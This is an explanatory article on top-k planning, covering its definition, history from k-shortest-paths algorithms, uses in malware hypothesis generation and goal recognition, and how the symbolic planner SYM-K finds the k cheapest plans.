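# Top-k planning: finding several good plans and testing them against further criteria

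## What does a planner compute, and what does top-k planning add?

Top-k planning is a problem in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that work out a course of action in advance. An ordinary optimal planner takes a description of a situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and returns one lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A top-k planner takes the same description and a number k, and returns the k lowest-cost sequences. A person or another program can then choose among them using criteria that the description leaves out, such as whether a plan is legal or whether the user likes it. Researchers posed the problem for planning only in 2014, but it descends from the 1950s problem of ranking routes through a network.

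### Planning tasks and plans

The setting is classical planning, the simplest kind, which assumes that a single agent acts in a fully known environment, that only the agent's actions change this environment, and that every action has one predictable outcome (Speck, 2022, *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*). A plan can therefore be a fixed list of actions, with no branches for things that might go wrong. The same general-purpose planner can work on elevator control or greenhouse logistics, provided somebody describes the problem in the right form.

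That description is the planning task. In the formalism that Speck uses, called SAS+, it has these parts:

- A finite set of state variables, each with a finite range of values. A state gives every variable a value.
- A set of actions. Each action has preconditions (values that certain variables must have before the agent can take it), effects (values that certain variables have afterwards) and a cost, which is a whole number and never negative. Variables that the effects do not mention keep their values.
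- An initial state.
- A goal condition, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open, so that many different states may satisfy it.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal condition holds, with each action's preconditions holding when it is applied. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. Cost is the only criterion in the task for comparing plans.

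*Symbolic Top-k Planning* (Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2020) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A robot with a gripper is in room A with a ball, and the ball has to end up in room B. The robot can pick the ball up and drop it in either room. It can move from A to B only while it holds the ball, and it cannot return from B. Every action costs 1.

Two variables are enough to encode this: the robot's room (A or B) and the ball's place (room A, room B or the gripper). They allow six combinations, but the robot can never reach the two in which it is in one room and the ball is in the other, so four states remain.

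| State | Robot | Ball | Possible actions | Cheapest remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (initial) | room A | room A | pick-up, leading to s1 | 3 |
| s1 | room A | gripper | drop, leading to s0; move, leading to s2 | 2 |
| s2 | room B | gripper | drop, leading to s3 | 1 |
| s3 (goal) | room B | room B | pick-up, leading to s2 | 0 |

For instance, the precondition of *move* is that the robot is in room A and the ball is in the gripper. Its only effect is that the robot is in room B. The ball stays in the gripper because the effect does not include the ball.

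The cheapest plan is ⟨pick-up, move, drop⟩, with a cost of 3. No plan costs 4, and two plans cost 5:

- ⟨pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop⟩, in which the robot puts the ball down once in room A before setting off;
- ⟨pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop⟩, in which the robot delivers the ball, picks it up again and puts it back.

The delivery-and-repeat plan reaches the goal after three actions and then continues. It still counts, because a plan only has to end in a goal state and may pass through one on the way. Each further round of picking up and dropping adds 2 to the cost and can happen in either room, so three plans cost 7, four cost 9, and so on without end. A planner that only has to find some plan could correctly return any of these. If the plan must be optimal, this task has exactly one correct answer.

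Many planners search for that answer using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. The last column of the table is a perfect heuristic for the robot task. A cruder one is 0 if the ball is in room B and 1 otherwise. Planners that guarantee optimal plans need an admissible heuristic, one that never exceeds the true remaining cost, because an overestimate could make the search miss the lowest-cost plan.

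### The k cheapest plans

Speck and colleagues define top-k planning as follows. Given a planning task and a natural number k, find a set P of plans for the task such that:

1. no plan outside P is cheaper than some plan in P (the cost condition);
2. P contains exactly k plans if the task has at least k, and otherwise contains all the plans there are (the size condition).

Plans count as different if their action sequences differ, even when they pass through the same states. With k = 1, top-k planning is the same as ordinary optimal planning, because P contains a single plan and no plan outside P has a lower cost. Speck also allows k to be infinite, which requires finding every plan.

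The size condition matters for tasks that have fewer than k plans. Each move in peg solitaire removes a peg, which limits the length of a plan and therefore the number of possible plans. Speck and colleagues report that the first seven tasks in one peg-solitaire benchmark have between 4 and 2,678 plans each. With k = 10,000, a planner should return every plan for each of these tasks.

The word "some" in the cost condition is easy to get wrong. *New Algorithms for the Top-K Planning Problem* (Riabov, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2014) says in prose that for each plan in the set, all plans of lower cost must be in the set too, which agrees with the cost condition. But its formula excludes a set only if an omitted plan has a lower cost than *all* of the set's members. Read literally, the formula would accept the robot's cost-3 plan together with a cost-7 plan for k = 2, because neither of the omitted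 cost-5 plans has a lower cost than the cost-3 plan. This is surely a slip, and it is corrected in the 2020 wording, which doesn't allow an omitted plan to have a lower cost than the highest-cost plan in the set.

Because of ties, a task can have more than one correct answer. For k = 2 the robot task has two, since either plan of cost 5 can accompany the plan of cost 3. For k = 3 there is only one, the plans of cost 3, 5 and 5. For k = 4 there are three, one for each plan of cost 7 that could take the last place. Two correct planners can therefore return different sets for the same task, and neither set is better under the definition.

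The ambiguity has no limit when actions are free. In Speck's running example, a Mars rover carries a drone that has to photograph two places, and the two possible orders cost the same. Speck presents top-k planning as a way to get both orders and let the user decide. But the rover drives at no cost, so it can shuttle between two neighbouring cells any number of times without making the plan more expensive. There are therefore infinitely many optimal plans, and for any k there is a set of k optimal plans that all photograph the same place first. Such a set satisfies the definition, so top-k planning guarantees the cost of the plans but not that they include a particular alternative the user hopes to see.

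### Soundness and completeness

Speck and colleagues call a top-k algorithm sound if it reports only valid plans and meets the cost condition. They call it complete if it always terminates and meets the size condition. As they point out, this definition of soundness includes optimality. One could also define a weaker soundness for algorithms that find k valid plans of any cost.

Neither property is very useful alone. An algorithm that always returns the empty set is sound, because the set contains no invalid plan and no plan that costs more than an omitted one. An algorithm that returns the first k plans it finds, whatever their cost, can still be complete.

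One method that Riabov and colleagues tried fails in a less artificial way. It finds a plan, forbids some of that plan's actions at the positions where they occurred, and plans again. They report that it never finds a plan that begins with a plan already in the list. On the robot task with k = 3, it would miss ⟨pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop⟩ and return a plan of cost 7 as the third plan. Returning that plan is unsound under the 2020 definition, although all three plans work.

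If a sound and complete planner returns k plans and all of them fail the later test, any acceptable plan costs at least as much as the most expensive plan in the set. If it returns fewer than k plans and all of them fail, the task has no acceptable plan.

### From ranked routes to ranked plans

A planning task is a compact description of a graph. Each state is a node, and each action available in a state is an edge to the resulting state, with the action's cost as its length. A plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state. If there are several goal states, one can connect each of them to an artificial end node by an edge of length 0. Top-k planning is the same problem as finding the k shortest paths in the graph.

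The robot's whole graph fits in a table of four rows, but in general the graph is too large to write out. The number of states is the product of the sizes of the variables' ranges, so 30 yes-or-no variables allow more than a billion states. Planners therefore work on the graph implicitly. *K-Best Enumeration* (Eppstein, 2014), a survey of algorithms that find the k best solutions to a problem, describes the general approach. The algorithm receives a starting point and a procedure that lists the neighbours of any point, and it can often find the k best solutions after exploring a small part of the graph. In planning, the actions' preconditions and effects supply that procedure.

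The k shortest paths problem is far older than its use in planning. Speck and colleagues date it to 1957 and to a report by Bock, Kantner and Haynes of the Armour Research Foundation, on an algorithm for finding and ranking paths through a network. Soon afterwards Bellman and Kalaba (1958), in *On k-th Best Policies*, derived equations for second-best routes. Write t(i, j) for the travel time from node i directly to node j, u(i) for the shortest time from i to the destination, and v(i) for the second-shortest. Whatever the first step of a second-shortest route may be, the rest of it must be a shortest or a second-shortest route from the next node. So v(i) is the smaller of two quantities:

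- the second-smallest value of t(i, j) + u(j) over all next nodes j;
- the smallest value of t(i, j) + v(j) over all next nodes j.

Bellman and Kalaba treated ties differently from today's planners. They ranked values, so routes of equal length share a place. By their ranking, the robot's third-best cost is 7, whereas the third plan in a top-3 set costs 5.

A decade later Dreyfus (1967), in *An Appraisal of Some Shortest Path Algorithms*, avoided the matter by assuming that no two paths have the same length. He allowed paths to revisit nodes and noted that the second-best path may even visit the destination twice, as happens when the robot delivers the ball, lifts it and puts it down again. He recommended a method that Hoffman and Pavley had published in 1959. It uses the fact that the second-shortest path always follows the shortest path up to some node, leaves it there by a different edge,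 and then takes the shortest way to the destination. In the robot task, one of the cost-5 plans leaves the lowest-cost plan at s1, by dropping the ball, and then proceeds optimally, while the other leaves it at s3, by picking the ball up again.

Later papers differed on whether to allow loops. Yen's *Finding the K Shortest Loopless Paths in a Network* (1971) excluded them. Eppstein's *Finding the k Shortest Paths* (1994) allowed them, and remarked that forbidding repeated nodes seems to make the problem significantly harder. Eppstein's algorithm takes time proportional to m + n log n + k for a graph with n nodes and m edges, if it may output the paths in a compressed form. A standard method takes time proportional to m + n log n to find a single shortest path, so each additional path adds very little time. Top-k planning inherited the version with loops, so the robot task has infinitely many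 plans, whereas it would have only one if states could not repeat.

Eppstein's algorithm needs the complete graph in memory, which rules it out for large planning tasks. K*, a later variant by Aljazzar and Leue (2011), builds the graph as it searches and can use a heuristic, which made the k shortest paths problem usable for planning. Riabov and colleagues at IBM were working on malware detection, where each plan is a possible explanation of suspicious network traffic and an analyst wants to see several. They defined top-k planning as a problem in its own right and reduced it to k shortest paths on the graph of states. They claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to formulate it, "at least for cost-optimal planning". Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, then built the first K*-based planner for tasks in PDDL, the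 common input language of planning systems.

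## Why return several plans if one is the cheapest?

The cheapest plan is the best plan only if the cost function covers everything that matters. The argument for returning several plans has three premises:

1. The cost function leaves out things that matter.
2. Some of these things are hard to write down in advance but easier to judge in a finished plan.
3. At least one of the plans that cost little more than the cheapest does well on them.

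If all three are true, generating several plans and judging them afterwards can give a better result than optimising an incomplete model.

Speck and colleagues use a journey from John F. Kennedy International Airport to the New York Hilton Midtown as an example on a poster. Suppose a planner minimises travel time and finds three routes (the times are invented): train and subway with two changes in 60 minutes, train and a short taxi ride in 65, and a taxi all the way in 70. A traveller with heavy suitcases may gladly spend ten more minutes to avoid the stairs. Another traveller may know that the subway line closed an hour ago. The model contains neither the suitcases nor the closure, but both travellers can find a suitable route in the list. Speck and colleagues have both kinds of case in mind, preferences that are difficult to model and conditions that change before somebody carries out the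 plan.

Cost functions generally leave some criteria out, and whether these are easier to judge afterwards depends on the criterion. A rule inside the model has to give the right answer for every plan the planner might construct, whereas a judge only has to assess the plans on the list. For example, a traveller may not know how many minutes a change of trains is worth and still be able to choose immediately between two routes. But "no more than one change" is easy to write down, so it may be better to build that rule into the search.

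The third premise is the least secure, because meeting the missing criterion may raise a plan's cost. In the robot task, suppose somebody wants the robot to put the ball down in room A ten times before it leaves. The cheapest plan that does this costs 23, and 55 plans cost less, so none of the 50 cheapest plans meets the requirement. More realistic requirements, such as safety checks and backup steps, also add cost, so a list of the cheapest plans will tend to leave them out.

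### Incomplete models

Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, observed that planning research mostly assumed a complete model and concentrated on finding plans efficiently. He argued that in many applications the first bottleneck is getting any model at all, however incomplete, and that the work of writing one makes the technology unusable. He called for "model-lite" planning, which would require less modelling but might offer less functionality. Riabov and colleagues presented top-k planning as one tool for this programme, since it can help with incomplete models, imperfect measures of quality and unreliable observations.

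Returning several plans helps much more with some gaps in the model than with others. If the model describes the actions correctly and only lacks a preference, every plan on the list works and someone only has to choose one. If an action's description lacks a precondition, every plan that uses the action may fail, and a longer list may only add plans that fail for the same reason. If the model lacks an action altogether, such as taking a ferry, no value of k will produce a plan that uses it.

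In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati handle wrongly described actions differently. They ask experts to list preconditions and effects that actions might have but that the model may be missing. This gives the planner information about where its model may be wrong, which a top-k list of plans doesn't contain.

### The cheapest acceptable plan

Generating plans in order of cost, cheapest first, has an advantage over collecting good plans in any order. If the planner skips no plans, and a test accepts all acceptable plans and no others, the search can stop at the first plan that passes the test, because no acceptable plan is cheaper.

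No acceptable plan costs less than the first accepted plan. To prove this, suppose that π is the first accepted plan and that some acceptable plan σ costs less. The planner never produces a plan before a cheaper one, so it must have produced σ before π. The test accepts every acceptable plan, so it would have accepted σ first, which contradicts the assumption that π was the first accepted plan.

Another acceptable plan may still have the same cost as π. In the robot task, suppose the test requires the robot to put the ball down in room A before leaving. The plan of cost 3 fails, and one of the two plans of cost 5 passes, so the procedure stops after two or three tests, depending on which plan of cost 5 comes first.

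Because of the cost condition, the same guarantee holds for a planner that returns all k plans at once, as long as the user picks the cheapest plan that passes the test. The test must also be correct. If it wrongly rejects plans, the chosen plan may cost more than necessary, and if it wrongly accepts them, the chosen plan may be unacceptable.

An empty result is much weaker evidence, since an acceptable plan may still lie further down the list. The user can ask for more plans, and Speck and colleagues note that one can keep creating them until they meet any requirement. Their planner SYM-K, also written SymK, suits this use because its search does not depend on k. But whether the procedure ever stops depends on the task:

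- If the task has finitely many plans, as in peg solitaire, the list eventually ends, and the procedure with it.
- If the task has infinitely many plans and every action costs at least 1, only finitely many plans lie below any given cost. The procedure therefore reaches an acceptable plan if there is one. If there is none, it runs forever. A test that requires the robot to finish in room A would reject every plan in the robot task, and there would always be another plan to reject.
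- If some actions are free, like the rover's drives, the procedure may never get past the plans of one cost, even though an acceptable plan exists.

### How many plans are enough?

A simple calculation gives a first idea of how large k should be. Assume that each plan passes the test with probability p, independently of the others. All k plans fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability

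1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The result is very sensitive to p:

| Chance that a plan passes | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

If each plan independently has a probability p of being acceptable, the user needs 59 plans for a 95% chance of at least one acceptable plan when p is 5%, 299 when it is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Nobody knows p beforehand, and it may change along the list.

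The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because cheap plans often resemble one another. In the robot task, every plan consists of the cheapest plan and extra rounds of picking up and dropping. A test that rules out a step in the cheapest plan, such as carrying the ball through the doorway, therefore rejects them all.

Suppose that 50 plans fall into five groups of ten, and that the plans in a group always pass or fail together. If each group has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one acceptable plan is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, compared with 92% if the plans passed or failed independently. The expected number of acceptable plans is 2.5 in both cases, but in the grouped case they come in batches of ten. The formula is therefore too optimistic when plans tend to share their faults. One remedy is to find the top k plans, cluster them and show one representative of each cluster,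 as Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues did in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*.

### Explaining suspicious network traffic

Malware detection motivated the first work on top-k planning, and it has little to do with users' tastes. In *Hypothesis Exploration for Malware Detection using Planning*, Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov (2013) wanted to help network administrators decide whether a computer was infected. Each plan is a sequence of steps that could have produced the observed traffic.

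Suppose a computer downloads something from a blacklisted domain and later exchanges more traffic than usual with advertising servers. A web crawler could have done both during normal browsing. Malware could also have infected the computer, contacted its operator unnoticed and started faking clicks on advertisements. The crawler is the more plausible explanation, because nobody observed any contact with an operator. A burst of Internet Relay Chat traffic between the two events would make malware more plausible, since crawlers do not use chat and malware may receive orders through it. Even so, a person may have been chatting while a crawler ran in the background.

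Sohrabi and colleagues expressed plausibility as cost. A plan must go through all observations in order and either explain each one or discard it as unreliable. Discarding an observation has a high cost, and malicious steps cost more than innocent ones, so the lowest-cost plan is the most plausible hypothesis. When observations are unreliable, that hypothesis can still be wrong, and the administrator therefore needs the next-best plans as well.

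No suitable top-k planner existed at the time. Sohrabi and colleagues instead ran LAMA, a fast planner that looks for one good plan, over and over, each time forbidding some of the actions in earlier plans. To test the method, they generated histories by random walks through a model of a computer's possible states, and derived observations from them with some noise and ambiguity. They counted a problem as solved if the true history appeared anywhere among the plans found within 300 seconds. There were 80 problems for each type of model, with between 5 and 120 observations:

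| Model | Solved in round 1 | Solved in rounds 2–50 | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted, 18 states | 56 | 4 | 20 |
| Random, 10 states | 18 | 12 | 50 |
| Random, 50 states | 8 | 5 | 67 |
| Random, 100 states | 3 | 3 | 74 |

The later rounds raised the number of solved problems from 85 to 109 out of 320, but they added only four solved problems on the hand-crafted model, the most realistic of the four models. These figures do not cleanly compare returning one plan with returning several, because LAMA can report more than one plan per round and Sohrabi and colleagues kept them all. The experiment also did not measure whether an administrator could pick out the true history from the list of plans, which averaged between 20 and 117 plans on the hand-crafted model.

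Many failures came from lack of time, and in some of the larger problems LAMA found no plan at all. Riabov and colleagues' later planner TK*, which uses the K* algorithm, was far faster. On malware problems with 120 observations, it took 0.26 seconds on average to find the 50 cheapest plans, while LAMA took about 10 seconds to find one optimal plan. They measured only speed, not how often the 50 plans included the true one.

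The same group also applied the approach to intensive care. *Knowledge Engineering for Planning-Based Hypothesis Generation* (Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, 2014) describes generating hypotheses about a patient's condition from clinical observations and refining them into a recovery plan.

### Recognising an agent's goal

Goal recognition runs planning in reverse. An observer sees part of what an agent does and tries to infer its goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016), Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea used the 1,000 cheapest plans as a sample of what the agent might be doing. They ranked the plans by a combined cost:

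V = cost of the actions + 2 × missing observations + 4 × noisy observations.

An observation is missing if the plan would have produced it but nobody saw it, and noisy if the plan cannot account for it. Plans with a lower V get a higher probability. A goal's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that reach it, so no single plan has to be right for this to work.

The experiments compared the top-k approach with an earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner and with a sample of 50 deliberately diverse plans, on more than 1,000 problems in four domains. The true goal was among the most likely goals, or at least had a probability above 5%, in 60% of problems with top-k plans, 59% with the earlier method and 83% with the diverse plans. When the researchers added two false observations, the figures fell to 46%, 35% and 79%. Top-k planning did especially badly in a network-intrusion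 domain, mainly because TK* ran out of time. Variety therefore helped more than low cost in guessing the goal, but top-k planning was better at recognising parts of the agent's actual plan, which it found with high probability in 43% of cases, against 25% for the diverse plans.

More recent work uses top-k planning to test goal recognisers. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the standard test problems come from a few heuristic-search planners and do not include different action sequences for the same goal. A recogniser that does well on these problems may therefore do badly when an agent reaches the same goal another way.

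Abdelwahed and colleagues used SymK to generate five plans per goal, then hid some of the actions from a goal recogniser. In one block-stacking example, a leading recogniser that saw half of the agent's actions identified the goal from only one of the five plans. The researchers propose scoring a recogniser by the fraction of a goal's plans from which it identifies the goal, and calling it resilient if that fraction reaches a chosen threshold. When the recogniser saw 10% of the actions, its precision (the share of its chosen goals that were correct) fell from 57% to 13% as the threshold rose from one plan in five to all five. When it saw every action, its precision fell only from 95% to 93%.

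The paper attributes the recogniser's weakness to planner bias, but some of the fall in its success rate comes from the stricter threshold, which requires success on all five plans. A recogniser with no planner bias and an independent 80% chance of success on each plan would meet that threshold only about 33% of the time.

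## How does SYM-K find the k cheapest plans?

SYM-K modifies symbolic search, which planners already used to find one cheapest plan. Symbolic search works on whole sets of states instead of examining one state at a time, as most planners do, so it often reaches the goal in several ways at once. Speck and colleagues point out that earlier symbolic planners reconstructed one of these plans and ignored the rest.

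### Sets of states as logical functions

One can describe a set of states by a function that returns 1 for every state in the set and 0 for every other state. If the variables that describe a state are all true or false, this is a Boolean function, and a logical formula can express it. For the robot task, three such variables are enough:

- r is true if the robot is in room B;
- g is true if the ball is in the gripper;
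- b is true if the ball lies in room B.

If g and b are both false, the ball is in room A. In s0 all three variables are false, in s1 only g is true, in s2 r and g are true, and in s3 r and b are true. The set {s0, s2} has the formula ¬b ∧ (r ↔ g), which means that b is false and that r and g have the same value.

Operations on sets become operations on formulas. The union of two sets is "or", their intersection is "and", and removing one set from another is "and not". To find the goal states in a set, a planner uses "and" to combine the set's formula with the goal formula, which is b here.

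A table with one row per state would be far too large for most tasks, so symbolic planners use a more compact form, the binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD is a graph with a starting node and two end nodes, 0 and 1. Every other node stands for a variable and has one outgoing edge for "false" and one for "true". The BDD for {s0, s2} has four such nodes:

- r (the starting node): if false, go to g₁; if true, go to g₂.
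- g₁: if false, go to b; if true, end at 0.
- g₂: if false, end at 0; if true, go to b.
- b: if false, end at 1; if true, end at 0.

We can check whether s2 is in the set by following the edges for its values. They lead from r to g₂, then to b, and then to 1, so s2 is in the set.

Two rules keep the graph small. Identical parts share their nodes, so g₁ and g₂ lead to the same node b. A node disappears if both its edges lead to the same node. For example, the set {s0, s1} needs no node for g, because the value of g makes no difference when r and b are false. With 30 variables, the set of all states in which the first variable is true has about 537 million members, but its BDD has only one node besides the two end nodes.

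Not every set has a small BDD, and the size can depend heavily on the order in which the variables appear along the paths. Suppose that 30 variables form 15 pairs, and that a state belongs to the set if both members of at least one pair are true. The BDD has 32 nodes if the members of each pair are next to each other in the order, but 65,536 if the first members of all pairs come before all the second members. Finding the best order is computationally hard, and some sets need an exponentially large BDD in any order.

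The size of the BDDs, rather than the number of states, therefore determines how much work the search does. In ordinary search, a better heuristic saves work because the planner examines fewer states. But in symbolic search, even a perfect heuristic can increase the work exponentially, because removing states from a set can turn a small BDD into a huge one. Speck describes a proof of this that uses the same kind of paired variables as the example above. SYM-K does not use a heuristic.

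### Actions and the image operation

Symbolic search also represents actions as sets, but these are sets of pairs. Each pair consists of a state in which the agent can take the action and the state that results. Such a set is called a transition relation. Its formula uses a second copy of the variables, r′, g′ and b′, for the resulting state. For the action *move* it is

¬r ∧ g ∧ r′ ∧ (g′ ↔ g) ∧ (b′ ↔ b).

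The first two parts are the precondition that the robot is in room A and holds the ball. The third part is the effect, and the last two parts keep the other variables unchanged. Among pairs of reachable states, only (s1, s2) satisfies the formula. The relation for *pick-up* contains (s0, s1) and (s3, s2), and the relation for *drop* contains (s1, s0) and (s2, s3).

All three actions cost 1, so a planner can merge their relations with "or" into a single relation of five pairs. This speeds up the search, but the merged BDD may become too large. The competition version of the planner, described in Speck's *SymK* (2023), stops merging actions when the BDD exceeds 100,000 nodes.

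The image operation computes every state that the agent can reach from a set S by one action in a relation T. On BDDs it has three steps:

1. Join the formulas of S and T with "and", which leaves only the pairs that start in S.
2. Eliminate r, g and b, so that a resulting state remains if at least one state in S leads to it.
3. Rename r′, g′ and b′ to r, g and b, so that the result is an ordinary set of states.

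For S = {s0, s2}, the first step leaves the pairs (s0, s1) and (s2, s3), and the result is {s1, s3}. The operation treats all members of S together, however many there are. The preimage operation works in the other direction and finds all states from which one action leads into a given set.

### Dijkstra's search with sets

Dijkstra's algorithm finds a cheapest path by expanding states (working out their successors) in order of their cost from the start. *Symbolic Search for Cost-Optimal Planning with Expressive Model Extensions* (Speck, Seipp and Torralba, 2025) gives pseudocode for the symbolic version, which keeps two lists of sets of states, both sorted by cost. The open list contains the states still to be expanded, and the closed list contains those already expanded.

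The search repeatedly takes the cheapest set of states from the open list and removes those it has already expanded. If a goal state remains, the search ends. Otherwise, it computes the image of the set for each action cost and adds the results to the open list. In the robot task, it expands {s0} at cost 0 and {s1} at cost 1. At cost 2 it finds s0 and s2 but discards s0, and at cost 3 it reaches s3.

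The BDDs don't record how the search reached a state, so the planner reconstructs the plan afterwards. It starts at the goal state, looks in the closed list for a predecessor with the right cost, and repeats this step from that predecessor until it reaches the initial state.

Discarding s0 at cost 2 does no harm if we need only one cheapest plan. But it rules out the plan in which the robot picks up the ball, puts it down in room A and starts again, because that plan returns to s0 at cost 2.

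### The three changes

Speck and colleagues turn this search into SYM-K by changing three things. When the search expands a goal state, SYM-K reconstructs every plan that leads there at the current cost. It doesn't discard states it has already expanded. And it stops when it has found k plans, or when it has already expanded every state in the open list and none of these states is on a plan it has found.

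If every action costs at least 1, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the initial state in the open list at cost 0. Start with an empty set of plans P.
2. If the search has already expanded every state in the open list, and none of these states lies on the path of a plan in P, stop and return P. This includes the case of an empty open list.
3. Take the set with the lowest cost c out of the open list. Call it S_c and store it in the closed list under cost c.
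4. If S_c contains goal states, reconstruct all plans of cost c that end in them and add these plans to P one by one. As soon as P contains k plans, stop and return P.
5. For each action cost a, compute the image of S_c under the actions of cost a, and add the result to the open list at cost c + a.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 is necessary because the open list may never become empty. For example, a task may have only one plan but also let the agent enter a room without an exit and switch a lamp on and off there. Each switch produces another state to expand, so a search for two plans that stopped only when the list was empty would run forever. SYM-K stops after expanding the dead-end states once, because none of them is on the path of the only plan.

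### The robot task, layer by layer

For k = 3, SYM-K expands six sets, which we can think of as layers:

| Layer | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | s0 | no goal state |
| S1 | s1 | no goal state |
| S2 | s0, s2 | no goal state |
| S3 | s1, s3 | one plan of cost 3 |
| S4 | s0, s2 | no goal state |
| S5 | s1, s3 | two plans of cost 5; stop |

The robot can either drop the ball in s1, which leads back to s0, or move, which leads to s2. SYM-K keeps both states in S2. S3 then contains s1, reached from s0, and s3, reached from s2. Since s3 is a goal state, the first reconstruction starts there.

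Only *drop* leads to s3, from s2, so SYM-K checks that s2 is in S2, the layer for cost 3 − 1. Two actions lead to s2: *move* from s1 and *pick-up* from s3. S1 contains s1 but not s3, so only *move* is possible. The predecessor of s1, through *pick-up*, is the initial state s0, which is in S0, so no cost is left over. Read forwards, the plan is ⟨pick-up, move, drop⟩.

SYM-K needs two more plans, so it expands S3 and S4. The second reconstruction starts from s3 in S5 and goes back to s2 in S4. This time both predecessors of s2 are in the right layer, because S3 contains s1 and s3, and the reconstruction follows both branches:

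- s1 in S3, s0 in S2, s1 in S1, s0 in S0. This gives ⟨pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop⟩.
- s3 in S3, s2 in S2, s1 in S1, s0 in S0. This gives ⟨pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop⟩.

The first branch passes through the initial state at cost 2 but continues, because two more actions have to come before that point.

Following every branch wastes no work on dead ends. Each state in a layer is reachable from the initial state at that layer's cost, so every branch yields at least one plan. The closed list therefore acts as a perfect heuristic for the backward search.

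If the user wanted more plans, the layers would keep alternating between {s0, s2} and {s1, s3}. The sets would not grow, but each layer with a goal state would yield one more plan than the previous such layer. A few small BDDs can thus represent any number of plans, and SYM-K lists the plans only at the end.

### Actions that cost nothing

SYM-K has to handle zero-cost actions separately. These actions lead to states with the same cost as the states they start from, so a loop of them would otherwise make SYM-K keep adding states to the current layer and never reach the next one.

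Speck and colleagues solve this with a smaller search inside each layer. SYM-K finds all the states that zero-cost actions can add to the layer before it applies any action with a positive cost. This inner search does discard states it has already found in the layer, so it has to end.

Suppose picking up and dropping cost 0 and moving costs 1. The first layer is then {s0, s1}. The robot moves from s1 to s2 at cost 1, and dropping then leads to s3 at no extra cost, so the second layer is {s2, s3}.

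Discarding states could lose plans, as it did in the ordinary search, so the reconstruction accepts any state in the same layer as a possible predecessor through a zero-cost action. It first takes the predecessor closest to the initial state. In the example, it goes from s3 to s2, then to s1 and s0, and finds ⟨pick-up, move, drop⟩ at a cost of 1. To find more plans, it continues backwards from s0 to s1 through a zero-cost drop, returns to s0 through a zero-cost pick-up, and repeats this loop until it has k plans.

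All these plans cost 1, so the answer is correct, even if the repetitions are of little use to the user. According to Speck and colleagues, SYM-K reports the cheapest plans in order of increasing length if the task has no free actions. With free actions, it may keep extending a loop without reporting a shorter plan of the same cost.

### Searching from both ends

SYM-K can also search backwards from the goal with the preimage operation, or combine both directions in a bidirectional search. The documentation of the current planner, SymK, recommends bidirectional search but notes that searching in one direction may be faster on some tasks.

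The backward search starts from every state that satisfies the goal condition. In the robot task, the goal formula b covers s3 and three impossible states. In one, the ball is in room B while the robot is still in room A, and in the other two, the ball is in room B and in the gripper at once. SymK can remove many such states because it works out beforehand which values of two variables can never occur together.

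Each direction has its own open and closed lists. The two searches meet when one expands a state that the other has already expanded. SYM-K then reconstructs all ways of getting from the initial state to the meeting point, and from there to the goal, at the costs with which the two searches reached that point. Every combination of a first part and a second part is a plan, so three first parts and four second parts make 12 plans. In the robot task, two ways of reaching s2 at cost 4 and one way of reaching the goal from there at cost 1 give the two plans of cost 5.

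Searching in both directions means that neither search has to cover the whole distance, and the planner can avoid the direction in which the BDDs become unwieldy. After each step, SymK chooses the next direction by comparing how long the last forward and backward steps took.

### Why the result is correct

Speck and colleagues prove that SYM-K is sound and complete. Its plans are valid because the reconstruction starts in a goal state, ends in the initial state and takes only steps that correspond to actions.

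SYM-K meets the cost condition. The first state of any plan of cost c is in S0. Whenever a state of the plan is in the layer for the cost of reaching it, step 5 puts the next state in the layer for its own cost, and nothing removes it. The plan's last state is therefore in S_c, and the reconstruction finds the plan unless SYM-K already has k plans. Because SYM-K expands layers in order of cost, it reports all plans of lower cost first. The argument fails for ordinary symbolic search, which may remove that next state. With free actions, the argument still works because the reconstruction considers all states in the same layer.

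Completeness depends on step 2 not stopping the search too early. Speck and colleagues prove this briefly, and for tasks without free actions the details can be filled in as follows. Suppose that step 2 stops the search while some plan is still missing. Then at least one state on that plan's path is still in the open list. Among the states in the open list that can reach the goal, let s be one that needs the fewest actions to do so.

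The search has expanded s before, since step 2 requires this. A shortest route from s to the goal starts at that earlier expansion. Every later state on the route has fewer actions left than s, so none of them can be in the open list. The search must therefore have expanded them all, reached the goal and reported a plan that passes through s. This is a contradiction, because step 2 stops the search only if s is on no reported plan's path.

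The search must also stop if the task has fewer than k plans. There are finitely many states, so the open list eventually contains no new ones. If a state on the path of a known plan keeps reappearing there, each new occurrence leads to another, more expensive plan. With finitely many plans this can't go on forever, so the condition in step 2 is eventually met.

### Drawing plans until one passes

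SYM-K uses k only in step 4, to determine when to stop. A search for 1,000 plans therefore begins the same way as a search for ten, so a user who rejects the first ten plans can let the search continue without losing any work.

In the current software, SymK passes each new plan to a plan selector, which accepts or rejects it. Users can write their own selector in C++ and ask for one accepted plan or the k best accepted plans. They can also set the number of plans to infinity, or limit the cost to a multiple of the cheapest plan's cost. For the robot task, a multiple of 2 sets the limit at 6, which leaves the three plans that cost 3 or 5.

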